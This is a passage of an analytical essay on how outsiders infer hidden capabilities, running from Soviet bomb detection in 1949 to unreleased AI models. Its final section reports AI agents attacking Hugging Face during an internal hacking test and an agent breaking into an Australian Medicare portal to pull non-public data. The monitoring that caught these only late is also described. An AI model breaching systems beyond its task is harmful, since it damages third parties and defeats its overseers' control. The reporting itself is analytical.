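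The third case is an open developer that closes. Silence is more notable from a company that usually explains its models than from OpenAI, whose silence is now expected. Meta is the clearest recent example. It had been among the most open of the large companies and scored highest in the first transparency index in 2023. In 2025 its score was half that of the year before, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 models, as Stanford Report (2025) describes. But Llama 4 disappointed many of the developers who tried it, so Meta's closing seems to have coincided with a setback. A break in habit shows that something has changed at the company, but the change can as easily be bad as good.

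### The supercomputers China left off the list

China had been open about its supercomputers, then went quiet, and it did have something to hide. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993, using a test called Linpack that measures how fast a machine solves a large system of equations. Owners decide whether to submit a result. The United States and China had competed for first place for years, and in 2021 the next milestone was an exaflop, a billion billion operations per second.

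No machine on the November 2021 list had passed that mark in the test, but the trade publication The Next Platform had already reported that China had two that could. A contact at a Chinese facility first mentioned them in April, complaining off the record that so much engineering work would go unrecognised. Confirming the story took several more months.

Scientific papers then let anyone check, because Chinese teams entered work done on the new machines for the Gordon Bell Prize, the most prestigious award in the field, and had to describe what they had used. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) reports simulating a quantum computer on a new Sunway machine, using 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or nearly 42 million cores in all. It gives the peak speed of a third of one processor as 4.7 trillion operations per second. That implies about 14 trillion for a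 whole processor and 1.5 exaflops for all of them, provided the quoted speed holds for the high-precision arithmetic that Linpack uses. Data Center Dynamics cites an outside estimate of 1.3 exaflops peak and 1.05 sustained for the Sunway machine, and 1.7 peak and 1.3 sustained for its sister machine, Tianhe-3.

The papers were good evidence that a machine existed, and they gave a minimum for its size, since the team might not have used all of it. The gap in the list was ambiguous by itself, because a country that had built no new machine would also have had nothing to submit. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, told Holly Chik of the South China Morning Post that "we know they exist" because researchers had written papers about using the machines.

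The owners stayed silent to avoid attention from officials, and keeping rivals ignorant of the technology had little to do with it. Washington had put several Chinese supercomputing centers and suppliers under trade restrictions. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist said submissions had stopped indefinitely because of the worsening relationship with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that Chinese researchers told Dongarra they were not allowed to submit. But the owners' scientists still wanted credit from other scientists, and seeking it revealed the machines.

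China returned to the list in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops. Addison Snell, an industry analyst, said its speed surprised him less than the decision to submit it. LineShine uses only Chinese-designed processors, so the US government has fewer supplies to cut off. It also reveals little about AI, because it came fourth in a test of the lower-precision arithmetic used in AI training, at less than half the speed of the American winner (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). The November 2026 list contained no other big new Chinese system (TOP500, 2026). If the outside estimates are right, the two machines from 2021 would still rank fourth and fifth.

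Some American companies are missing from the list too. Microsoft has a machine in the top ten, but xAI does not, although it has trained models on a cluster that would probably rank near the top. AI companies have never routinely submitted their clusters, so nobody takes this absence as evidence that xAI is hiding the cluster.

### DeepSeek published first and surprised people later

Publishing openly doesn't guarantee that the right people are paying attention. At the end of December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 with a detailed technical report. DeepSeek described the model's design and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, explicitly excluding earlier research and experiments. Anyone could download both the report and the model.

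A month later, on 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value as investors decided that AI might need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. By then DeepSeek's chatbot was topping the app-store download charts, and the cost figure that alarmed investors had been public since December.

Specialists had noticed at once. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, remarked on the tiny training budget the day V3 came out. Part of the surprise in January was justified, because DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public model of that kind. The rest came from people who made large decisions about AI without reading technical reports or having anyone to tell them which ones mattered.

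DeepSeek's openness also had limits. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of downloadable models, had an average transparency score of only 30. Publishing a method and a finished model does not reveal the training data or what the company has not released.

### Job advertisements

Companies can easily withhold a paper, but they cannot hire specialists without telling them roughly what the work is. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic advertises for experts in dangerous subjects under very specific titles, and that a spokesperson said naming the exact harm is necessary to reach the right candidates. Anthropic says these people test its models and strengthen its safeguards. An outsider who saw only the job titles might wrongly suspect that the company was developing the dangerous capability itself.

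Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, reviewed the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in March 2026. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device. One was for a camera engineer on a battery-powered portable product, another was for a researcher who could run models on the device, and a third mentioned custom chips. From these, they inferred a portable gadget with a camera and its own AI processor. OpenAI also had 21 openings related to chip design, while Anthropic, which was not developing chips, had none. DeepMind's nine robotics roles suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

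All of these are new lines of business, which the analysts think are what job postings reveal best. Postings reveal much less about a better version of an existing model, because the same researchers can build it with the same skills. Research made up only 12 percent of Anthropic's open roles and 7 percent of OpenAI's. Sales and customer support was the largest category at both, and over the past year it had grown from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. A sudden internal breakthrough would probably not change those figures for months, if at all. A posting may also lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

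A job advertisement that mentions a security clearance, the official vetting that gives access to state secrets, is decent evidence that a company has a government customer but poor evidence of anything more, such as a hidden program. A company that sells software to a defence ministry needs vetted staff whether or not it has a secret model. OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten openings for people to sell to government, a few of them specifically for national security customers.

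Denain and Hutcheson did not test how often readings like theirs prove correct. Until someone matches old advertisements to the products that did or didn't follow, including advertisements for roles that led to no product, the likelihood ratio of a job advertisement is a guess. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page offers a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings that could be used for this.

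### Staff who move and staff who may not travel

Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from the talent-data firm Zeki that Fortune published. People who change jobs know much more about the company they are leaving than the one they are joining, so these moves are a poor guide to what Anthropic has in its laboratory. Pay and reputation can explain them, and so can publication rules. Zeki's researchers thought DeepMind's tighter limits on publishing might have weakened one of its main attractions for people who want to publish. If so, the missing papers and the departures have the same cause and are not independent signs of trouble or secrecy.

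Staff moves matter more for how long a lead can last. Sixty percent of the people who left DeepMind went to three direct competitors. Contracts forbid them to take documents, but they still remember which approaches worked. Such moves therefore tend to erode a lead based on an idea, but not one based on owning more chips.

China has begun to restrict such movement. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, and that officials were choosing people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). In September China extended the rules to the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying a later Bloomberg report. The reports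 rely on unnamed sources, and the ministry that Bloomberg asked in May did not respond.

These limits resemble what a government would do to protect a secret project, and Beijing has long applied similar ones to nuclear scientists. But China had other reasons to act. Meta had agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, and Beijing was demanding that the deal be undone. American companies were also offering a few researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales considered a sufficient explanation in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University thought China was protecting capabilities it already had. The limits don't show whether China was ahead, because a government that was behind and afraid of losing its best people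 would impose the same ones.

The travel rules also undermine the kind of check that Peierls made on German physicists. If Chinese researchers now stop appearing at conferences abroad, the rules are enough to explain their absence, which is no longer much evidence of what they are working on. The names of the people who need permission would be more useful, since they would show which teams officials value most.

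## Radioactive debris and the Soviet bomb of 1949

A government that forbids its scientists to publish or travel still cannot keep the debris of an open-air bomb test inside its borders. On 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, an American weather plane picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. At the time, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The air samples established that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb, but they could not have helped anyone predict it.

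### What fission leaves in the air

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it usually breaks into two unequal fragments. These fission products have too many neutrons to be stable, so nearly all of them are radioactive. Each kind has a fixed half-life, the time in which half its atoms decay, which is 2.75 days for molybdenum-99, 12.8 days for barium-140 and 64 days for zirconium-95. Any of these isotopes that existed when the Earth formed decayed long ago. Uranium in rocks still splits by itself, as Flerov and Petrzhak had found, but far too rarely to put a noticeable amount of barium-140 into the air. The radioactivity that an air filter ordinarily collects comes mostly from radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground, and most of it fades within hours or days.

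Fresh barium-140 at high altitude points to a recent chain reaction, in either a bomb or a reactor. A bomb makes all its fission products in about a millionth of a second, and they decay together. A reactor that runs for months keeps making new ones, so the long-lived products build up while the short-lived ones level off. A reactor also keeps most of its fission products inside the fuel. The main exceptions are gases such as xenon and krypton, which escape when workers dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium.

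### Xenon over Germany

The Americans first looked for such a gas during the war. Sometime between the autumn of 1943 and the spring of 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the physicist Luis Alvarez how to find out whether Germany was operating reactors. Alvarez chose to look for xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days and hardly reacts with anything, so it drifts on the wind until it decays. He designed equipment that trapped the gas on activated charcoal aboard a bomber, but the flights over Germany found none.

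According to the Department of Energy's *Luis Alvarez and the Manhattan Project* (2016), there was nothing to find, because the German program had largely stalled. But the clean samples could have had other causes. Germany might have had a reactor but not yet dissolved any of its fuel, so most of the xenon would have stayed inside. The aircraft might have missed the plume. The Germans might also have let the fuel cool before dissolving it, since only about a sixteenth of the xenon-133 is left after three weeks. The samples were therefore strong evidence against a large plant that was steadily extracting plutonium, but weak evidence against an experimental reactor.

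Peierls's lecture lists could also have missed a small project. Still, the two results supported each other, because an unlucky wind could not have affected the lecture lists. A team of scientists and intelligence officers settled the question by following the Allied armies into Europe and seizing papers and people. By November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that the German bomb project had never really got going.

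### Strauss asks who is watching

Groves's intelligence organisation fell apart after the war. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, attributes this to the belief that the Soviets would need years, perhaps decades, to build a bomb. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the American bomb program. He asked whether anyone was monitoring the atmosphere for a foreign test. James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, replied, "Hell! We must be doing it!", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. A few phone calls showed that nobody was.

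In September General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force, which set up a secret unit called AFOAT-1. An explosion thousands of miles away might be detected by its ground tremors, sound or debris, and most experts thought debris the least promising. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, expected a bomb exploded high in the air to leave particles too few and too small to collect, and called the program nonsense. Frederick Henriques was chief scientist at Tracerlab, a young Boston company that made radiation instruments. In March 1948 he calculated that the vaporised bomb should condense as it cooled, forming particles large enough to collect.

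American bomb tests in the Pacific that spring, Operation Sandstone, gave AFOAT-1 a chance to compare the methods. It tried almost every method, including telescopes trained on the moon in case the flash reflected off it. Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, reports that seismometers more than 500 miles away could not detect even the largest shot, which had the force of 49,000 tons of TNT (49 kilotons). Sound detectors picked up that shot at 1,700 miles but an 18-kiloton one only at 1,000. Aircraft collected debris as far away as the Azores, including tiny metal spheres of the kind Henriques had predicted. Because the Americans had set off these bombs themselves, they also learned what debris from a known bomb looked like after a long journey, which they could not have learned by monitoring the Soviet Union.

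AFOAT-1 still had to fight for money. It asked for $30 million for its research, and the Pentagon's research board cut that to $12 million and then to $6 million, according to an account that Doyle Northrup, the unit's technical director, wrote with Rock for the CIA's classified journal.

The Naval Research Laboratory built a much cheaper system after its physicists noticed that radiation counters on their roof gave higher readings when it rained. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes how rain ran off large, clean aluminium roofs in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, into tanks. Operators added aluminium sulphate to make the fine particles sink so that chemists could recover them. The laboratory wanted $80,000 for a network of these stations, while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its flights.

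### Alert 112

By the spring of 1949 WB-29s, bombers converted for weather observation, were flying regular routes from Alaska to Japan and the North Pole. Every three hours the crew put new filter paper into a holder outside the fuselage, without knowing why. After each flight, technicians measured the papers with a Geiger counter. The alert threshold was 100 counts a minute until 1 August 1949, when it was lowered to 50.

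The system had set off 111 alerts, all of them false. Volcanoes and earthquakes explained some, and ordinary variation in background radioactivity explained others. Some aircraft kept giving positive readings because they had been contaminated at the Pacific tests. On that record alone, the next alert had perhaps one chance in a hundred of being caused by a bomb.

Alert 112 came from a filter paper exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska on 3 September. It gave 85 counts a minute, too few to trigger an alert under the threshold used in July. But a second paper from the same aircraft gave 153, so the debris would have been detected under the old threshold too.

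Technicians in Alaska kept measuring how quickly the radioactivity of the first filter paper faded. In Washington, AFOAT-1's staff plotted the measurements over the Labor Day weekend, and the results looked more and more like fresh fission products. The staff still hesitated. Northrup and Rock recall that a classified chart, left in the room after Friday's intelligence briefing, gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely. The staff's caution was reasonable after 111 false alarms, but the chart's forecast was much weaker evidence than it looked, and it nearly outweighed good measurements.

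They sent more aircraft. On Monday, 5 September, a plane from Guam recorded 1,000 counts a minute. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights ranged from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which measured above 1,000 counts a minute. Early on 7 September, Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley telephoned to report that it had found barium and cerium, and later that morning it reported molybdenum.

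The cloud was by then crossing the Atlantic, and on 10 September the Americans told the British that it was about to pass north of Scotland. The British sent up aircraft to look for it and found it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the case, points out that Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning the British might have missed important evidence.

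### Working out the date

A filter catches an unknown fraction of an unknown quantity of debris, so the amount of barium on it cannot show when the barium formed. The ratio between two fission products can, because the unknown fraction cancels out. Each product decays according to

activity after *t* days = starting activity × 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is its half-life and activity means the number of decays per minute. Dividing the formula for barium-140 by the one for zirconium-95 gives

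ratio after *t* days = starting ratio × 2^(−*t* × (1/12.8 − 1/64))

The difference between the two fractions is 1/16, so the ratio halves every 16 days.

Laboratory work and earlier tests show that the starting ratio for plutonium is roughly 5.5. In a hypothetical example, a chemist measures a ratio of 3.9 on 6 September, which is 5.5 divided by the square root of 2, or 1.41. The ratio halves every 16 days, so the explosion happened eight days earlier, on 29 August.

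A 5 percent error in the measured ratio would move this date by about a day. Molybdenum-99 gives a more precise date because its ratio to zirconium-95 halves in less than three days, so the same error moves the date by only about five hours. After a month, though, only about one two-thousandth of the molybdenum is left, so the sample has to reach a laboratory quickly.

Tracerlab calculated the date of fission from several isotopes. The dates should all agree if the debris came from a bomb, but not if it leaked from a reactor, which makes its fission products over weeks or months. Agreement also guards against errors that arise because elements condense out of a fireball at different temperatures, which can leave a filter with too much of one and too little of another.

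Accounts differ on how precise the result was. According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, an hour earlier than it actually occurred. Documents from September 1949 are less precise. AFOAT-1 dated the explosion to between 27 and 30 August, the air force's chief of staff to between 26 and 29 August, and the navy to probably no earlier than 24 August. Gordin writes that American officials settled on 27 August and believed that date until the mid-1950s. The ranges are a better guide to what the Americans knew at the time, and all of them include the true date.

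### Where it happened and what exploded

Meteorologists traced the cloud backward from the places where aircraft had met it. They had no wind measurements for its first few days, over Soviet territory, so for much of the route they used a theoretical wind calculated from air pressure and the Earth's rotation, which can be wrong by 25 percent in either direction. Their maps covered 35 to 170 degrees east, roughly from Moscow to the Pacific, with the more likely areas shaded. This method could trace the cloud to the Soviet Union but could not identify the test site.

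Analysts checked recordings from the army's sound detectors in September and found nothing. Once they knew from the debris roughly when the explosion had occurred, they looked again and found signals at two stations that had been too faint to stand out. From these they placed the test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and estimated its force at about 20 kilotons.

Chemists had several ways to identify the bomb's material. Plutonium and uranium-235 produce the same kinds of fission products in different proportions. Plutonium makes several times as much ruthenium-106, for example. A bomb also scatters the plutonium it doesn't consume. Navy chemists separated a tiny plutonium sample from the Kodiak rainwater, and the sample gave off about ten alpha particles a minute. The length of an alpha particle's track in photographic emulsion depends on its energy, and these tracks were the right length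 for plutonium. The plutonium's mix of isotopes later pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

The debris also contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Tracerlab concluded that the bomb probably had a plutonium core inside a tamper of ordinary uranium, a heavy shell that holds the core together slightly longer during the explosion. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had the same arrangement. The resemblance was a clue to how the Soviets had built a bomb so quickly, and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs for spying a few months later explained much of their speed.

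Debris from later explosions, including China's first in 1964, also gave analysts information about bomb designs. After a Soviet test in August 1953, Los Alamos physicists worked out from the debris that the device had alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a fusion fuel, compressed by ordinary high explosives. The debris lacked the very heavy elements, such as einsteinium, that the first American hydrogen bomb had created in 1952. So the physicists could tell that Soviet designers had not yet discovered the American method of using one nuclear explosion to compress a second stage. The Soviets discovered it in 1954. This kind of evidence became much scarcer after 1963, when a treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground.

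### The experts and the announcement

On 9 September, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a cautious memo, *Report of Surveilance* (1949), on the possible causes of the radioactivity. He listed an atomic explosion in Asia first, followed by volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford. According to Lynch (2019), *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, the list also included waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant, and a volcano had erupted in northern Japan on 2 September.

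These doubts were sensible, but chemical analysis resolved them. Volcanoes don't produce barium-140. Gas from Hanford would not have carried the mixture of solid fission products found on the filters, and an accident at a Soviet plant would have released fission products of different ages. John Manley of Los Alamos recalled that by 14 September about 95 percent of the experts working on the data thought the source was a bomb.

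Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, chaired a panel to review the evidence. Its members included Oppenheimer, who had dismissed the method eighteen months earlier. The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the navy and the British. Some of their samples came from different sources, including filters over the Pacific, rain in Alaska and British flights over the Atlantic, so a mistake in one laboratory could not account for all the results. On 20 September the panel reported that the evidence fitted a bomb similar in composition to the first American one, and that the other explanations it had considered were technically unlikely.

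AFOAT-1 nearly lost its funding in the same weeks. An earlier review had recommended cutting its research, and by 16 September the Pentagon's research board had ordered the unit to stop further spending. The board's chairman reversed the order after learning what it had found. If the first Soviet test had come a year later, the Americans might have had a much weaker system for detecting it.

On 23 September, White House officials were still discussing whether to wait for more analysis when the president's press secretary took a phone call. He told them the announcement had to go out at once because a rumour of the test was about to become public. The White House also wanted to announce the test before Moscow could boast about it, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). In *Statement by President Truman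 in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman said there was evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union within recent weeks. He did not use the word "bomb", give a date or explain how the Americans knew.

Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own program. Burr writes that they did not know the United States had a system for detecting it, and learned how it worked from spies in the British embassy. If they had known earlier, they could have made detection harder, though it is not clear by how much. They could hardly have hidden a 1949 test underground without years of extra work.

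### Why the forecast failed

On 20 September, the day Bush's panel reported, analysts in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates again gave mid-1953 in a paper as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. They had given this date for more than a year, most prominently in Hillenkoetter's 1948 memo to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the forecast changed.

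| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the estimates became more precise and less accurate. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months, which is roughly true of its earliest date, but its most probable date was off by nearly four years.

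The analysts' main mistake was to judge Soviet progress by the supply of uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of it, and the Americans and British had bought up the rich foreign supplies. The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, treated the apparent shortage as a firm limit on Soviet progress. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable low-grade uranium in the Urals.

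The analysts also used the American program as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one Fermi started in December 1942. They added the time the Americans had needed to get from there to a bomb and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. Steury thinks the American experience was a poor guide, because the Soviets had spies, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work, but the two programs took nearly the same time. The Americans went from first reactor to first test in 31 months, and the Soviets took 32 months after Kurchatov started his first reactor in December 1946. The 1947 calculation was wrong mainly because the analysts did not know that this reactor had already been running for about six months. They treated January 1950 as the worst case, though, and over the following year they put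 more weight on 1953.

The CIA had evidence that might have corrected the ore estimate. In 1946 a German physicist, Adolf Krebs, crossed into West Berlin after a job interview in the Soviet Union. He reported that a team under Nikolaus Riehl, a German uranium specialist, was producing uranium on an industrial scale at Elektrostal, near Moscow. An older report in the files recorded three ten-ton carloads of ore going to the same place. Intercepted letters from the German scientists to their families confirmed where some of them worked. Krebs also said that a former director of the Czech uranium mines was prospecting near Tashkent, so the analysts knew the Soviets were looking for more ore. The CIA also knew of calcium shipments that implied far more uranium production than the ore estimate allowed.

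The analysts kept the ore estimate and concluded that the uranium program must be going badly. But such a large calcium order would have been very unlikely if the country had so little uranium to process, so the shipments should have made them doubt the estimate. Zlotnick's warning about the Cuban refugees applies here too, since a firm belief can lead an analyst to discount the evidence that would change it.

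People who have studied the failure explain it differently. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific backgrounds trusted measurements more than reports from agents, and that the office was preoccupied with Germany and Italy. None of the office's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with atomic energy. Houghton emphasises that collection and analysis were scattered across several agencies, so nobody could combine the evidence. These explanations are compatible, but bad organisation doesn't explain why the analysts discussed the calcium in writing and then set it aside.

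Detecting the test was much easier than forecasting it. The detection teams were looking for a single event with almost no innocent explanation, and they had practised on American bombs. The forecasters had to judge the speed of a program from early traces, with no known Soviet case to check their methods against. Debris could not help them, because it appears only when a finished bomb explodes. In July 1948 a navy chemist collected pond water in Alaska and found no fission products, which showed that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the open air in the previous several years. The Kodiak rainwater was clean from April to August 1949. Both results were correct, but neither could show how close the Soviets were to the test they carried out on 29 August.

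### Krypton-85 and plutonium production

Earlier warning would have to come from the production of bomb material. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a gas with a half-life of about 10.8 years. It doesn't react with other substances and rain doesn't wash it out, so it builds up in the atmosphere and spreads around the world within a couple of years.

The amount of krypton-85 released indicates how much plutonium a country has made, because the fissions that supply the neutrons for making plutonium also create krypton. A reactor run for weapons makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ becquerels of krypton-85 (one becquerel is one decay per second) for each gram of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's threshold, comes with about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ becquerels. Cold War analysts estimated Soviet production by measuring the krypton in the air, subtracting what Western plants had released and attributing the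 rest to the Soviet Union.

Subtracting known krypton-85 releases from the atmospheric total gives a useful estimate of hidden production only if the hidden producer accounts for a large part of the total. Suppose the atmosphere contains 100 units, known plants account for 80, and each figure could be off by 5 percent. The remainder is then 20 units, give or take about 6. If the hidden producer had released only 2 units, the uncertainty would be larger than the release. The atmosphere now holds about 1.5 becquerels of krypton-85 per cubic metre, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ becquerels in total, mostly from civilian reprocessing. Separating enough plutonium for one bomb would add about a fifty-thousandth of that. To detect a small program, an observer has to catch its plume close to the plant.

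Krypton-85 would not have given much warning in 1949 either. The Soviets began extracting plutonium only months before the test, and the krypton from one bomb was small compared with what American plants had already released. The gas is released only in reprocessing, so it gives no information about fuel still in a reactor or storage pond. The ratio of krypton to plutonium rises the longer fuel stays in the reactor, so an observer who assumes short irradiation will overestimate the plutonium from a plant that handles power-station fuel. A plant's owner can also trap the gas on cold charcoal, at some expense. A country that makes its bombs from enriched uranium, as China did for its first test, releases no krypton-85 from its enrichment plants.

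## How unreleased AI systems have become known

An AI company can test its newest model on its own computers without releasing physical evidence of how well it did. The chips give off heat, but they would give off just as much if the model got every answer wrong. A successful AI test therefore releases nothing like the barium and plutonium that the wind carried out of Kazakhstan after the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Outsiders still learned of several unreleased models in 2026, because a model acted on someone else's computers, or because its owner announced what it could do or accidentally exposed a description of it.

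### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had found an intruder in its systems earlier that week. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had run the whole attack. Its investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was responsible. They suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

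Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August. The other was "an even more capable pre-release model", which OpenAI later described as a research prototype it had never intended to release.

According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it within days. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day, about a week after the peak, staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*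 (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

The log was poor evidence of a hidden model, because a released model with its safeguards removed might have left a similar log. Outsiders learned that an unreleased model was involved only because OpenAI told them.

Even OpenAI's account does not show how much better the prototype was than the models customers could use. The prototype led the effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol and about 700 agents also took part. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. A released model might have done much of the same work under those conditions. Separating the prototype's contribution would require repeating the test with each model alone.

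### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, without anyone at the agency noticing. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

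Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the breach from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

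The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the unreleased model at the time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", though he had an interest in playing it down. Even an investigator who knew that an AI agent was responsible could infer little about the model's capabilities from a breach that simple, since a much weaker system, or a person, might have managed it too.

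### The draft announcement of Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, became public by mistake. On 26 March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post naming it was in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the store also held details of a private event for chief executives. Two cybersecurity researchers examined the files at Fortune's request, and one counted nearly 3,000 that had never appeared on Anthropic's public pages, according to Quartz. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up an outside publishing tool and closed the store after Fortune contacted the company.

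Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. A spokesperson called it "a step change" and the most capable model the company had built.

The leak established that the model existed and gave outsiders the owner's opinion of its quality. But a draft announcement is advertising, and would probably praise the model even if it were only a modest advance. The spokesperson's confirmation makes the praise a little more credible, because Anthropic expected to release the model and customers would soon have noticed any exaggeration.

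Anthropic seems unlikely to have planted the draft, since thousands of other files were exposed alongside it and the story embarrassed the company. A suspicious rival might wonder anyway, as Beria did about the British bomb report, which he distrusted partly because it seemed too good. A rival would still have had to find one of the customers using Mythos to learn what it could actually do.

### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

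Mathematics has given outsiders a much better view of what an unreleased model can do, because they can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it. OpenAI has published several sets of such results. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026 and posted the attempts. In May it shared a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics.

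On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize and asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but found its 166 pages so hard to read that they had learned little from them.

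OpenAI had also provided a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says the versions may differ because its models found two different proofs.

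On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and corrected others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even if a fifth of the groups turned out to be wrong, the nearly 300 left would still be strong evidence that the system can do original mathematics.

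The manuscripts are weaker evidence of how easily it does so. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9 percent of the problems. It put the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If the unpublished attempts took as long, the company used about 32 hours of such thinking for every group it published. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems its model failed to solve.

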